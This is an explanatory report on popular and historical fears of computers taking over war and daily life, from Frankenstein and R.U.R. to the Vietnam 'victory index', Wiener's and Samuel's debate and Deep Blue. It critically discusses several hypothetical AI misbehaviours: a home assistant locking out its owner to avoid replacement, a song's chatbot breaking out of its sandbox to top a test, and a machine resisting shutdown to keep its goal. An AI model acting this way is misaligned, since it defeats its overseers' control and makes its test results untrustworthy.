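# Fear of Computers Taking Over War and Daily Life in Popular Art and Commentary

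## The fear and the terms used to describe it

Since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, novelists, film-makers, songwriters and newspaper columnists have imagined computers taking over daily life and eventually war. In the popular version of the fear, computers first beat people at chess, then sort the world's data, then drive cars, and sooner or later plan wars, perhaps against the people who built them. People rarely defend this sequence step by step. They find it persuasive because some of the steps have already happened, which makes the last one seem inevitable.

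A blog article from Oxford University Press (2018) quotes newspaper reports on the first British computers, which raised both extinction and chess. One newspaper warned that human beings might become "victims of their own brain products". The press found an early version of the ACE, a computer designed by the mathematician Alan Turing, "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". Reporters also repeated Turing's claim that a computer in Manchester "will think out its own moves" at chess.

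Columnists in 2026 raise the same concerns about newer machines. On the progressive American site Common Dreams, *AI as War, Surveillance, and Environmental Disaster* moves from writing aids, dating apps and self-driving vehicles to drones that kill civilians. *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button*, on the same site, lists finance, energy, health, education and warfare as fields that people are handing over to systems they barely understand. In *Hollywood Warned Us About the Robot Dogs. Now They're Real*, The AI Philosopher (2026) begins with an afternoon of shooting arcade robots with a son and recalls decades of films and cartoons whose message was that humans will eventually have to fight machines.

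It is less clear exactly what these writers fear. Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula* asks whether AI is clever enough to plot the killing of all humans, or so stupid that a "hallucination" (a confident falsehood from an AI system) will turn a false alarm into a world war. The first danger requires a way to shut the machine down, and the second requires someone to check its output. A writer who emphasizes one danger, a choice media scholars call framing, has already partly chosen the remedy.

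People would fear AI to some extent whatever it did. In *Beyond Belief*, written for the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2024) find that advanced AI has eight of thirteen "fear factors" from the risk expert David Ropeik, including novelty, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. These factors help explain why people are afraid, but they do not show whether the fear is justified.

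### Four fears

Most stories about computers in charge express one of four fears, sometimes two at once. The rest of this report identifies which fear each film, song and headline expresses and checks whether the facts support it.

Error is the fear that a machine will be wrong and people will act on its output. For example, a bank's software marks an honest payment as fraud, and a clerk freezes the account because of the warning. Thorne, in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, retells a military case from a CNN investigation. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This second use matters as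 much as the first, because it made a chatbot's guess look like official intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air before an official looked more closely and found the mistake. One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", though this is one person's judgement.

The fear of literal obedience is that a machine will do what people told it to do and not what they meant. For example, a driver asks a navigation program for the shortest route, and it sends them down a farm track because that route is the shortest. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* describes an extreme case in which people order a superintelligent AI to do whatever it takes to stop humans making war, and it gets rid of the humans. Quinnell (2015), in *The real danger of artificial intelligence*, expected that if an AI ever exterminated mankind, it would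 be working "exactly as designed", but not as its designers intended.

Sceptics sometimes dismiss this fear by confusing it with the fear of hostile machines. City A.M.'s *Malevolent superintelligence?* attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom the belief that intelligent machines will be hostile, and mocks his example of a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. The column reasonably traces the idea to *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Goethe's poem of 1797, but the enchanted broom in that poem is not hostile. It floods the house because the apprentice told it to fetch water and cannot remember the word that stops it.

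The fear of misuse is that those who own or command a machine will use it to harm others. For example, a jealous husband might hide a tracking app on his wife's phone, and the app would work just as he intends. In *The Real Danger of AI*, Johnstone (2026) says the most immediate threat is that AI is under the full control of "humans who are stupid and evil". Better software would not reassure someone who holds this view, because it would make the machine more effective at causing harm.

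Revolt is the fear that a machine will act against its makers to gain or keep control. An imaginary household example is a home assistant that detects that its owner means to replace it and locks him out of the settings. A column in the Daily Hampshire Gazette, a Massachusetts newspaper, predicts that AI and humanity will come to see each other as enemies, because people want a servant and AI wants independence. *AI Goes Rogue*, an article on the website of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, sets out the usual reasoning, in which a computer becomes sentient, thinks better than people do, perhaps improves its own software, and sees no reason to let inferior minds control it. The last step is an unsupported assumption, because greater intelligence would give a machine more ways to resist control but not necessarily a wish to resist.

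Some cases involve both literal obedience and revolt. The American Conservative column also compares humanity to an ant hill on a building site, which the builders flatten without hating ants. The trouble with such a machine starts when it literally obeys a badly worded goal. Once it prevents its makers from correcting that goal, it is also in revolt, regardless of what it feels, if anything.

### Programs, learning systems, language models and agents

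Artificial intelligence is a loose term. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's description of AI as an attempt to make computers do "the sorts of things that minds can do". BBVA OpenMind's *The Past Decade and Future of AI's Impact on Society* defines intelligence as "the capacity to do the right thing at the right time", which does not require consciousness or wishes.

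An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to a South Korean column, OhmyNews' *"AI라고 말하는 사람은 적"이라는 트럼프, 사태가 심각하다*. The order changes only the name and keeps the old legal definition of AI. This adds to the confusion over terms, because researchers use "superintelligence" for a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, and the column reports broad agreement in the industry that no such machine exists yet.

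Four kinds of system matter for the stories and the news. The first is a fixed program, which follows rules that people wrote in advance. Examples include traffic lights on a timer and the "frustratingly limited" customer-service chatbots that The Free Press Journal's *From Fiction To Fact* contrasts with their successors. When a fixed program goes wrong, a programmer can in principle find the faulty rule.

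People build a system that learns from data by supplying examples, such as thousands of emails labeled "spam" or "not spam", and a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels. Because nobody writes the final rule, the system is hard to inspect. It may also fail on cases unlike its examples.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a learning system trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. It can produce fluent text that is wrong, and Thorne argues that such systems give an answer when they should indicate that they have no reliable one. In an experiment by Thorne and his colleagues, non-specialists could not tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from real expertise.

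An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, to carry out a task over many steps. After each action, it reads the result and chooses what to do next. Unlike a chatbot, which only shows its answer to a person, an agent can act on its own mistakes.

People tend to call all of these "the computer" and to picture the first kind. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, suggests that the chess champion Garry Kasparov may have made this mistake when he expected a computer's play to feel mechanical. Screenwriters more often make the opposite mistake and give the computer a human mind.

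According to a sceptical passage on the Future of Life Institute's website, a program that labels a picture correctly lacks the wider competence of a person who could give the same label, and fears of runaway AI are a category error about how far capabilities carry over. The objection is sound for a chess program, which cannot drive a car, let alone plan a military campaign. It is much weaker for language models, because a single model can write code, summarise intelligence and play out a war game, although that does not mean it does each of them reliably.

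### Ability and delegation

Ability is what a machine can do, and delegation means giving it the authority to act. A machine can have much of one and little of the other. A modern car may be able to steer itself while its driver keeps the function switched off, and a crude timer with no intelligence has full authority over a road junction. In 2015, Quinnell worried about this mismatch. He thought that the forecasts of fully autonomous cars by 2020 meant giving AI "too much control too soon".

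Hill and Gerras similarly separate "we should not do it" from "we cannot do it". They argue that people who dislike the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill talk themselves into believing that no machine could do it well. That warning is fair, but they go further and conclude that moral objections should not limit this weapon because they have seldom stopped others. A poor record of restraint is evidence about what armies will do, but it does not settle what they ought to do.

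Armies and companies mostly describe arrangements between full human control and full delegation. Decision support is software that sorts, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before it happens. Both depend on that person checking the machine's output, which is made less likely by automation bias, people's tendency to accept such output without enough checking. Thorne argues that as software finds more of the targets, the human role shrinks to approving what the machine has already picked out. Such approval still formally meets the requirement for a human in the loop.

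Delegation also needs far less ability than the films suggest. According to Thorne, Ukraine's defence ministry said in August 2026 that its forces were using more than 70 AI and computer vision systems to strike targets. Some can lock on to a target so that a drone completes its attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator. The machine controls the last stretch of flight and only needs to recognise its target. Consortium News describes a much larger step, "robot generals" that would send combat orders to soldiers.

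Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023), a film critic's summary of Hollywood's record, fits the same distinction. It says that audiences in the late twentieth century worried about ceding control to technology, which is delegation, and that audiences now worry about losing control, which can mean revolt. This division by century is too neat, since both worries are much older than film and often appear in the same plot.

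### Older stories and a classification

Stories of intelligent machines go back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, as the Royal Society notes, but most of the stock ideas come from two later works. In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a student builds a living creature, recoils from it and abandons it. The creature turns to murder after everyone it approaches has driven it off, and Shelley puts much of the blame on the student for abandoning it. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920, first staged 1921) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a factory sells artificial workers, and governments buy them as soldiers. After much misuse, the robots revolt and kill all but one human. Čapek spreads the blame among owners who would not give up their profits, states that armed the robots and a scientist who altered them to be more like people.

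In 2019, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, researchers at Cambridge, surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries to classify such stories. According to Baker, the selection included the 35 highest-grossing robot films, older fiction that was still in print or had become classic, and non-fiction such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). This selection favours stories that reached a large public, so it is a poor guide to how common each fear is among all stories. Cave and Dihal found four hopes, each paired with a fear. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal later turned these eight hopes and fears into plain statements for a British opinion survey, roughly as follows.

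| Hope | What AI might bring | Paired fear | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Medicine that lets people live forever | Inhumanity | People become more machine than human |
| Ease | Computers take over daily tasks | Obsolescence | Machines replace people, above all at work |
| Gratification | A perfect friend, always available | Alienation | People prefer machines to one another |
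| Dominance | Smarter weapons and a stronger military | Uprising | Computers become more powerful than people |

The bottom row pairs war, as a hope, with loss of control, as a fear. The reasoning is that people with a comfortable life want the means to defend it, but fear that their own armed power will turn on them. Uprising is therefore close to revolt. Dominance, however, is a hope only for those who hold the weapons. Those the weapons are used against see it as misuse, and the scheme has no separate place for that fear, or for the fear of error or of machines obeying orders too literally.

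The gap shows when Baker applies the scheme to *Minority Report* (2002). She finds all four fears in the film, including uprising, though no machine in it rebels. The police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, and the danger is a faulty prediction that officers treat as fact. Cave and Dihal also limited their claim to stories of the English-speaking West, and a reply to them, *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata*, examines the same hopes and fears in terms of gender.

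## Songs, cartoons and jokes about computers taking charge

Cave and Dihal surveyed films, novels and non-fiction, but many people encounter the fear of computers in much shorter works. A Vietnam-era joke, a comic song from 2007, a cartoon from 2018 and a song from November 2026 each centre on a different fear.

### The computer that won the Vietnam War

The best-known version of the joke appears in Summers's *On Strategy* (1982), a US Army colonel's study of why America lost in Vietnam. In the joke, officials of the new Nixon administration in 1969 feed a Pentagon computer all the data on the United States and North Vietnam, including population, manufacturing capability and numbers of tanks, ships and aircraft. They ask when they will win. The computer answers in a moment, "You won in 1964!" Summers wrote that soldiers passed the story around in the closing days of the war, and he retold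 it in nearly the same words in *Lessons* (1983).

The story is probably invented. Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* (2017) records another version, which the military historian James Willbanks told in Ken Burns and Lynn Novick's documentary about the war. In this version, set in 1967, the computer processes punch cards for a whole weekend and answers that the United States won in 1965. Willbanks called the story apocryphal.

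The joke expresses the fear of error, although the computer has calculated correctly. The United States was far stronger by every quantity on the punch cards. But Summers wrote that national will, a people's readiness to go on fighting, did not fit into the computer. Officials made the mistake when they assumed that the things they could count would decide the war.

Nextgov looked for a real program behind the story and found something similar. On 27 October 1967, the Wall Street Journal reported that US strategists wanted a "victory index", a single number combining enemy infiltration, casualties, recruiting, pacified hamlets and cleared roads. Intelligence officials could not work one out and had orders to keep trying. Nextgov suggests that a trial calculation could have placed the index's peak in the past, making the war appear already won, but offers no record of such a result.

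By then the military did have a working system for one ingredient, the hamlets. "Pacification" roughly meant bringing the South Vietnamese countryside under the Saigon government's control, though Americans in Vietnam never agreed on a definition. *Computing War Narratives* (Young, 2017) recounts that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the CIA in October 1966 for a way to measure pacification's progress. The CIA received the request on a Monday, and McNamara approved its proposal that Friday. The Hamlet Evaluation System ran from 1967 to 1973 and covered more than 12,000 hamlets, the communities that made up a village. Some had 50 inhabitants and others had 20,000.

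Each month, a US district advisor graded every hamlet in his district from A (friendly) to E (contested) on eighteen indicators, nine for security and nine for development. Typical indicators were whether the Vietcong were present at different times of day and how many households owned a radio. Provincial staff reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon, where the letters became numbers, from five for an A to one for an E. The average of the eighteen numbers was the hamlet's overall grade. Officials could then add up the populations of hamlets by grade and report what share of the country lived in hamlets rated C or better, which they counted as relatively secure.

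Because the grades were averaged, clinics and schools could offset armed attacks. A hamlet with a D on all nine security indicators and a B on all nine development indicators would get an overall C, and its inhabitants would count as relatively secure. In a revised version from 1970, the advisors no longer assigned the grades. They answered more factual questions, and a program combined the answers using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability as evidence comes in. Ctrl + All's *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)* lists a program called "Bayesian Score". The change made the grading more uniform but could not supply facts that nobody had collected.

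The system produced about 90,000 pages of data and reports a month. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification effort, told reporters in 1967 that his staff could question the computer and get "answers of any kind". He meant looking up details of hamlets, which the computer could do, not forecasting the end of the war. Still, it is easy to see why soldiers who had heard such briefings enjoyed the joke.

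According to Nextgov, decision makers wanted to see progress, which put pressure on those who gathered the data to report favourable results. In the Army-funded *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) compared the advisors' ratings with those of villagers, hamlet chiefs and outside analysts, using Saigon University students as interviewers. They judged the security ratings reasonably reliable and the development ratings less so, and they found no evidence that advisors inflated their figures. But they tested only whether different observers agreed. They openly acknowledged that they could not test whether the observers were right, because there was no independent measure of pacification. There could also be pressure at higher levels. Young reports that officials rejected a study which found an earlier hamlet programme harmful, removed it from the records and commissioned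 a more favourable one.

Pool and colleagues wanted to fix one of the smaller gaps by changing the worksheet so that advisors could record the work of groups the Saigon government did not sponsor. Richard Goodwin, a speechwriter for Presidents Kennedy and Johnson whom Nextgov quotes, listed larger gaps: the intentions of Hanoi, the will of the Vietcong, the state of South Vietnamese politics and the loyalties of the peasants. A survey of southern hamlets could reveal little about Hanoi and nothing about how long American voters would tolerate the war. Summers, writing in 1983, thought the contest for the villagers' support was secondary because the main threat was the North Vietnamese army, which would mean that even a perfect hamlet score measured the wrong thing.

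The figures were useful for studying hamlets, which the advisors had observed. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a later statistical study, used them to show that killings of civilians depended on how firmly each side controlled the territory. The computer in the joke is instead given national totals and asked about the whole war.

### Two songs and a cartoon

"Robots", by the New Zealand comedy duo Flight of the Conchords, is about a robot revolt. Bret McKenzie and Jemaine Clement performed it in "Sally", the 2007 pilot of their HBO series. It had already been around online and on stage for a while, sometimes as "The Humans Are Dead", according to The A.V. Club's *With “Robots,” Flight Of The Conchords struck down the human race*. Their label, Sub Pop (2007), released a live recording on 7 August that year.

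The song is set in the year 2000, which it treats as the distant future, although that year was already seven years in the past by 2007. Two robots recall killing their human masters because, much as in *R.U.R.*, they had learned to think and people made them work unreasonable hours. As Tiny Mix Tapes describes it, they then feel profound regret and launch into a "binary solo" of zeros and ones. They have also stopped using the word "negative" because it depresses everyone. The comedy depends on giving machines the grievances and manners of office workers, and McKenzie and Clement mock the revolt story at least as much as they share the fear behind it.

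Randall Munroe's xkcd web comic *Robot Future*, published on 16 March 2018, is a timeline that marks the present, the moment when AI can control unstoppable swarms of killer robots, and the moment when it becomes self-aware and rebels, followed by question marks. Munroe labels the stretch after the rebellion as the part that lots of people seem to worry about. He worries about the period between the swarms and the rebellion, when the robots still obey people who could misuse them.

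The cartoon's hover text adds that flying robots already kill people, and that Munroe worries about "who the machines give power to". A fan commentary, explain xkcd's *1968*, reads this as a question about which humans the machines will favour once they have taken over, and credits Munroe with more trust in a sentient AI than in people. A plainer reading, that whoever owns the swarm gains power over everyone who does not, fits the timeline better. Munroe had made a similar point in an earlier cartoon, described in explain xkcd's *652*, where he joked that the future had already arrived in the form of robot assassins patrolling the skies. Those were aircraft that people flew by remote control.

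In the song "Working As Intended", the singer plays a chatbot that compares itself to a genie. The forum user ProtectOurFreedom (2026) posted the full lyrics on Free Republic, an American conservative site, on 18 November, crediting them to Telosapien and dating the song 1 November. At the start of the song, the chatbot follows every request to the letter and ignores any rule the client forgot to mention. Testers had asked it for a high score on a test of its abilities, so it got the top score by breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

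Halfway through, the song turns to misuse. Whoever owns the server decides what the chatbot tells people, and rival groups start an arms race by each buying a persuasive voice of their own. The chatbot also admits that no argument can persuade it to exceed the limits its makers set. It is therefore less obedient than it claimed at the start, because it serves the user only until the user's wishes conflict with the owner's. At the end the singer repeats the title phrase and asks, "Whose intention?"

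Two of Telosapien's claims are weaker than the rest. The chatbot says it is too compliant to be misaligned, but AI researchers count this kind of literal obedience as misalignment. It also says it cannot deceive, because deception needs a motive and a motive needs a soul. But a program can mislead people without feeling anything if its training rewarded misleading answers.

### The list argument

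All four works draw on an argument that also runs through the newspaper columns. It starts from a list of things machines have learned to do and ends with machines in command. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Machines have taken over one task after another.
2. Success at one task predicts success at the next.
3. Authority follows ability, so people will put machines in charge of whatever machines can do.
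4. Whatever holds authority will turn on its makers.

None of these works makes the full argument that computers will take charge. "Robots" begins after they already have. Munroe assumes that computers will gain ability and authority, and worries about the time before any rebellion. Telosapien gives the machine great influence but denies that it wants anything. The Vietnam joke is a counterexample, since its machine is good at counting tanks but useless at predicting wars.

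Machines have taken over many tasks, but often only part of a job. Young notes that before electronic computers, a hundred women needed a month to calculate a single artillery firing table, and computers ended that work. In Vietnam, computers did the tabulating, but advisors still had to travel to dangerous villages and judge what they found there. Lists of what machines have taken over also leave out failures such as the victory index and SAGE, the computer network that tracked aircraft over the United States from about 1960 and was obsolete by the time its builders finished it.

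When each machine did a single thing, as a chess program does, its success was weak evidence that computers would succeed at other tasks. General-purpose language models make that inference stronger, because improving one model often improves its performance on several tasks at once. It would now be rash to declare any intellectual task permanently out of reach for computers.

The inference is still hard to apply to war. Programmers can run code and see within seconds whether it works, and a model can practise on millions of examples. Nobody can refight a war to check a strategy, and the enemy adapts. Summers quotes the British analyst Gregory Palmer on American planners who assumed a rational opponent. When North Vietnam refused terms that their theory implied it should accept, the planners concluded that Hanoi was bluffing and that a little more pressure would work. A more capable machine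 built on the same assumption could make the same mistake faster.

However capable a computer is, someone has to give it authority. The computers used in the Vietnam War had very little ability by present standards, yet their output shaped what senior officials believed about the war because McNamara and his staff valued numbers. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, two of the Pentagon's leading analysts, later protested that nobody had ever claimed their planning system could settle the crucial questions of the war. Summers was unimpressed because he thought whoever frames a question can also predetermine its answer. On his account, a method of analysis can dominate decisions without anyone formally putting it in charge.

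If one army lets machines decide in seconds, its rivals will be under real pressure to do the same. A defender of the list would say that this competition removes the choice, but governments can respond in different ways, including by agreeing on limits, so the list does not describe a law of history.

The claim that whatever holds authority will turn on its makers is false as stated. Traffic lights, for example, have authority over junctions but don't turn on the people who made them. To make the claim plausible, its defenders must restrict it to machines that pursue long-term goals and can foresee that someone may stop them, and then explain why such a machine would resist. "Robots" offers overwork and resentment, which are human reasons. AI researchers have a better explanation, which is that a machine with almost any goal is less likely to achieve it if someone switches it off, so it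 may try to stay on even without resentment. That argument deserves a serious answer, but it doesn't rely on anything in the list, and victories at chess and skill at sorting data are no evidence for it.

A chain of premises like this can seem more certain than it is. A reader might accept that machines have taken over many tasks, and give each of the other three premises an 80 percent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all three hold would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. A 51 percent chance of catastrophe would be alarming, but it would be far from inevitable. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false, because machines might escape control in some way the list doesn't mention.

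### What the short forms leave out

A cartoon can show the exact order of events. Munroe uses just two brackets to separate the fear of obedient weapons from the fear of rebellious ones, a distinction that many full-length columns blur. But the drawing has no scale, dates or probabilities, and it does not identify who would own the swarm or explain why nobody could stop it. A reader would need all of this information to prevent the outcome.

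The joke accurately captures the difference between being stronger on paper and winning. To keep it short, it leaves out the people who chose what to count and others who doubted the figures at the time. Because the computer gives the absurd answer, listeners laugh at it and put some of the blame on it. Summers used the story to criticise political leaders for failing to win public support for the war, but someone who hears it without reading his chapter could easily think it is about bad computers.

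In "Robots", McKenzie and Clement explain the uprising in a couple of lines and skip from overwork to extinction. This leaves out the years when people would have decided how much power to give the robots and whether to keep a way of stopping them. Telosapien is longer and makes an argument, but its form weakens that argument. The chatbot insists that its "I" is only grammar and that nobody is inside, yet it has to say so in the first person, as a sly and rather likeable character.

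## From chess machines to war machines

The list argument usually starts with chess, and scientists started there too. In the late 1940s, before any program could play a full game of chess on a computer, they linked chess-playing machines to government and war. *WarGames*, which ends with a military computer playing noughts and crosses, came out more than thirty years later.

### Dubarle, Shannon and the governing machine

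On 28 December 1948, Le Monde published a review of *Cybernetics*, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer, Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar and philosopher who, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, had trained in mathematical logic. The book had come out two months earlier, and Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the first reactions to it in the general press.

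The full text, reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021) by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group critical of technology, lists machines that already existed or seemed close. One kind predicted where an aircraft would be, so that gunners could aim ahead of it. Another would play chess better than the average player and never miss a checkmate in three moves. Dubarle argued from the first that a machine could forecast what people would probably do, and from the second that a machine could find the best decision. A *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, would do both for a whole society. It would make the state the best-informed player in every field, able to offer everyone else a choice between ruin and cooperation with its plan.

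Dubarle therefore went from chess to politics, not to war, and he feared misuse. He also raised a good objection to his own idea. Human affairs, he wrote, are like games whose rules are incomplete and change during play, partly because the players react to each result. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. He thought a society could be stable enough for the machine only if most people were kept unaware of what the skilled players were doing or handed their decisions to a privileged few. By September 1950 he was calmer. Triclot quotes him as writing that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was still time to think about it.

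Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, explicitly connected chess machines to military uses. His paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) listed other machines that the same techniques might produce, including machines for making "strategic decisions in simplified military operations", translating languages and orchestrating a melody. Shannon believed that all of these were possible in the immediate future. In a popular article of the same year, *A Chess-Playing Machine*, he explained that chess was an ideal starting point because its allowed moves and its goal, checkmate, are sharply defined. The word "simplified" is important because the moves and goal of a war are not sharply defined.

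Wiener took Shannon's suggestion seriously. In the 1954 revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his book for general readers, he wrote that Shannon was not "talking moonshine", because the mathematical theory of games had already made a deep impression in Washington. He feared that a person or group would use Dubarle's governing machine to control everyone else, though he thought the machine far too crude to seize power itself. He also thought that officials who applied a mechanical technique to policy already formed a sort of governing machine on both sides of the Cold War.

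### How a chess program chooses a move

A program of the kind Shannon described starts from the current position and generates every legal move, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply. These moves form a tree of possible continuations of the game. Hsu (2013) notes in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess by C.E. Shannon* that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to about 1,000 positions. Two moves by each side lead to about a million. No computer can follow the whole tree to the end of the game, so the program stops after a certain number of moves.

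It then scores the position at the end of each branch. In the early programs, people wrote the scoring formula. A simple one counts nine points for a queen, five for a rook and one for a pawn, and adds points for pieces that can move freely. Shannon also had the program look a move or two further when a position was unstable, for example because an important piece was about to be captured. Otherwise the score might include a queen that would be lost on the next move.

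Finally, the program works backwards from the scores to the present position, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program's side and taking the branch with the highest remaining score on its own moves. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* calls this a minimax procedure, because it maximises the lowest score that the opponent can force. Programmers have since found ways to skip branches that cannot change the result, and many modern programs learn their scoring formula from millions of games.

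The same procedure can compare two military plans. Suppose the enemy has two possible replies to each plan, and a program scores the four outcomes as follows.

| | Scores after the two replies | Worst score | True values | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5 or 3 | 3 | 1 or −1 | −1 |
| Plan B | 9 or 2 | 2 | 9 or 2 | 2 |

The program picks plan A because its worst score is 3, while plan B's is 2. But suppose plan A also destroys a city's water supply, a harm of 4 points that nobody included in the score. Plan A's true outcomes are then 5 − 4 = 1 and 3 − 4 = −1. Plan B is better whatever the enemy does, because even its worst outcome, 2, is better than plan A's best. This is a simple example of what people fear about literal obedience, that a program will follow its score exactly and still fail its makers.

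A smaller omission would also have misled the program. Plan A leads by one point in the worst case, so any unscored harm from Plan A greater than 1 reverses the correct choice. A faster computer would not help, because searching deeper with the same formula only finds high-scoring plans more reliably. It could even make things worse, since the more plans a program examines, the more likely it is to find one that gains a few points by sacrificing something the score ignores. Someone has to notice what the formula is missing and add it, ideally before the plan goes ahead.

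Minimax's assumption that the opponent will find the best reply can also mislead. It protects against a brilliant enemy but can lead a commander to miss chances against an ordinary one. Wiener later pointed out that Admiral Nelson did not fight on that assumption. Nelson knew that the continental navies were inexperienced, and he took risks that would have been foolish against an equal. A commander who expected the enemy to miss the reply that leads to 2 might choose plan B for the chance of 9, even without knowing about the water supply.

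### Wiener's war game and Samuel's reply

Wiener applied the problem of the incomplete score to war in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which the journal *Science* published the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) started from an IBM program that played checkers. The program compared games it had won with games it had lost and adjusted the weights in its scoring formula accordingly. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that a machine could produce things people had not put into it. He granted that people could in principle understand anything such a machine did, but warned that they might not understand it until after the damage was done.

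He thought it quite likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. The machines could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity. Weapons would also change before anyone had gathered the experience. Programmers would therefore have to train the machines on war games, as armies already trained their officers. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, a machine might win a "nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including national survival.

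Wiener also gave a civilian example, in which the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because nobody wants the bottles. He compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. If people cannot stop a machine in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* points out how closely these passages match the concerns of that online forum, where people discuss the risks of AI.

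Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in Science on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces. In his view, a machine has no will and, apart from an occasional malfunction, produces nothing that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who believed otherwise either believed in magic or thought the human will was an illusion.

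Samuel was right that his program had no will, and this weakens one argument in Wiener's article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of dull Roman masters, and argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. But Greek slaves had wishes of their own before they were enslaved, while a checkers program has none. The comparison therefore does not show that better machines will come to dominate their owners, and most stories of machine revolt are weak for the same reason.

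The war game, by contrast, doesn't require a machine with a will. The machine in Wiener's example does exactly what its programmers specified. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" describe how this could cause harm. If a programmer sets the goal of winning on points, and destroying a city gains points, then destroying the city becomes a subsidiary intention. The two men also used "put in" in different senses. Samuel meant that people's instructions determine what the machine does, while Wiener meant that people may not foresee what it does. Both can be true of the same program, as with the one Samuel wrote, which regularly surprised him by winning.

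Samuel's reply is also less convincing today in one respect. He chose the features that his program weighed, such as the number of pieces, but nobody writes the rules that a modern language model follows, so it is much harder to trace one of its answers back to anything a programmer intended.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981 he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, in which he wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation (Samuel, 1981). He thought events had shown those fears to be largely unjustified. That was reasonable for factories and offices, but events were much weaker evidence about war. As far as anyone outside government knows, no state had let a learning machine decide whether to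 launch its missiles, so twenty years without a disaster could not test a warning about such a machine.

Samuel and Wiener agreed more about responsibility than their quarrel suggests. In the same comments, Samuel objected to people "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener had written that anyone who throws his responsibility onto a machine will find it coming back to him. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a reporter asked Wiener whether computers would get the upper hand, and he answered that the danger was real and was "essentially intellectual laziness". Both men blamed people, but they disagreed about whether the people in charge would notice their mistake in time. Wiener had the better argument on this point because he gave the machine's greater speed as a reason they might not.

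Journalists preferred the older, more dramatic story. Burck's long Fortune feature, *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Wiener reported that some of his friends expected a machine to play chess at master level within 10 to 25 years. They were right. Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, earned a master's rating in the United States in 1983. Beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, took longer. He lost his first game against IBM's Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996 but won the match by 4 to 2. IBM improved the machine, which could now examine about 200 million positions a second, and the two met again in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. On 11 May he lost the sixth in 19 moves, and Deep Blue won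 the match by 3½ to 2½.

Before the match began, the press had presented it as a contest between humanity and machines. Newsweek's cover called it "The Brain's Last Stand". The morning after Kasparov lost, the New York Times used a headline that could have described a battle, "Swift and Slashing, Computer Topples Kasparov". Many people followed the games on IBM's website, and most of the audience in New York wanted Kasparov to win. He told reporters that he was afraid when he saw something well beyond his understanding, and he hinted that a human player had helped the machine in the second game. IBM denied it, refused a rematch and retired Deep Blue.

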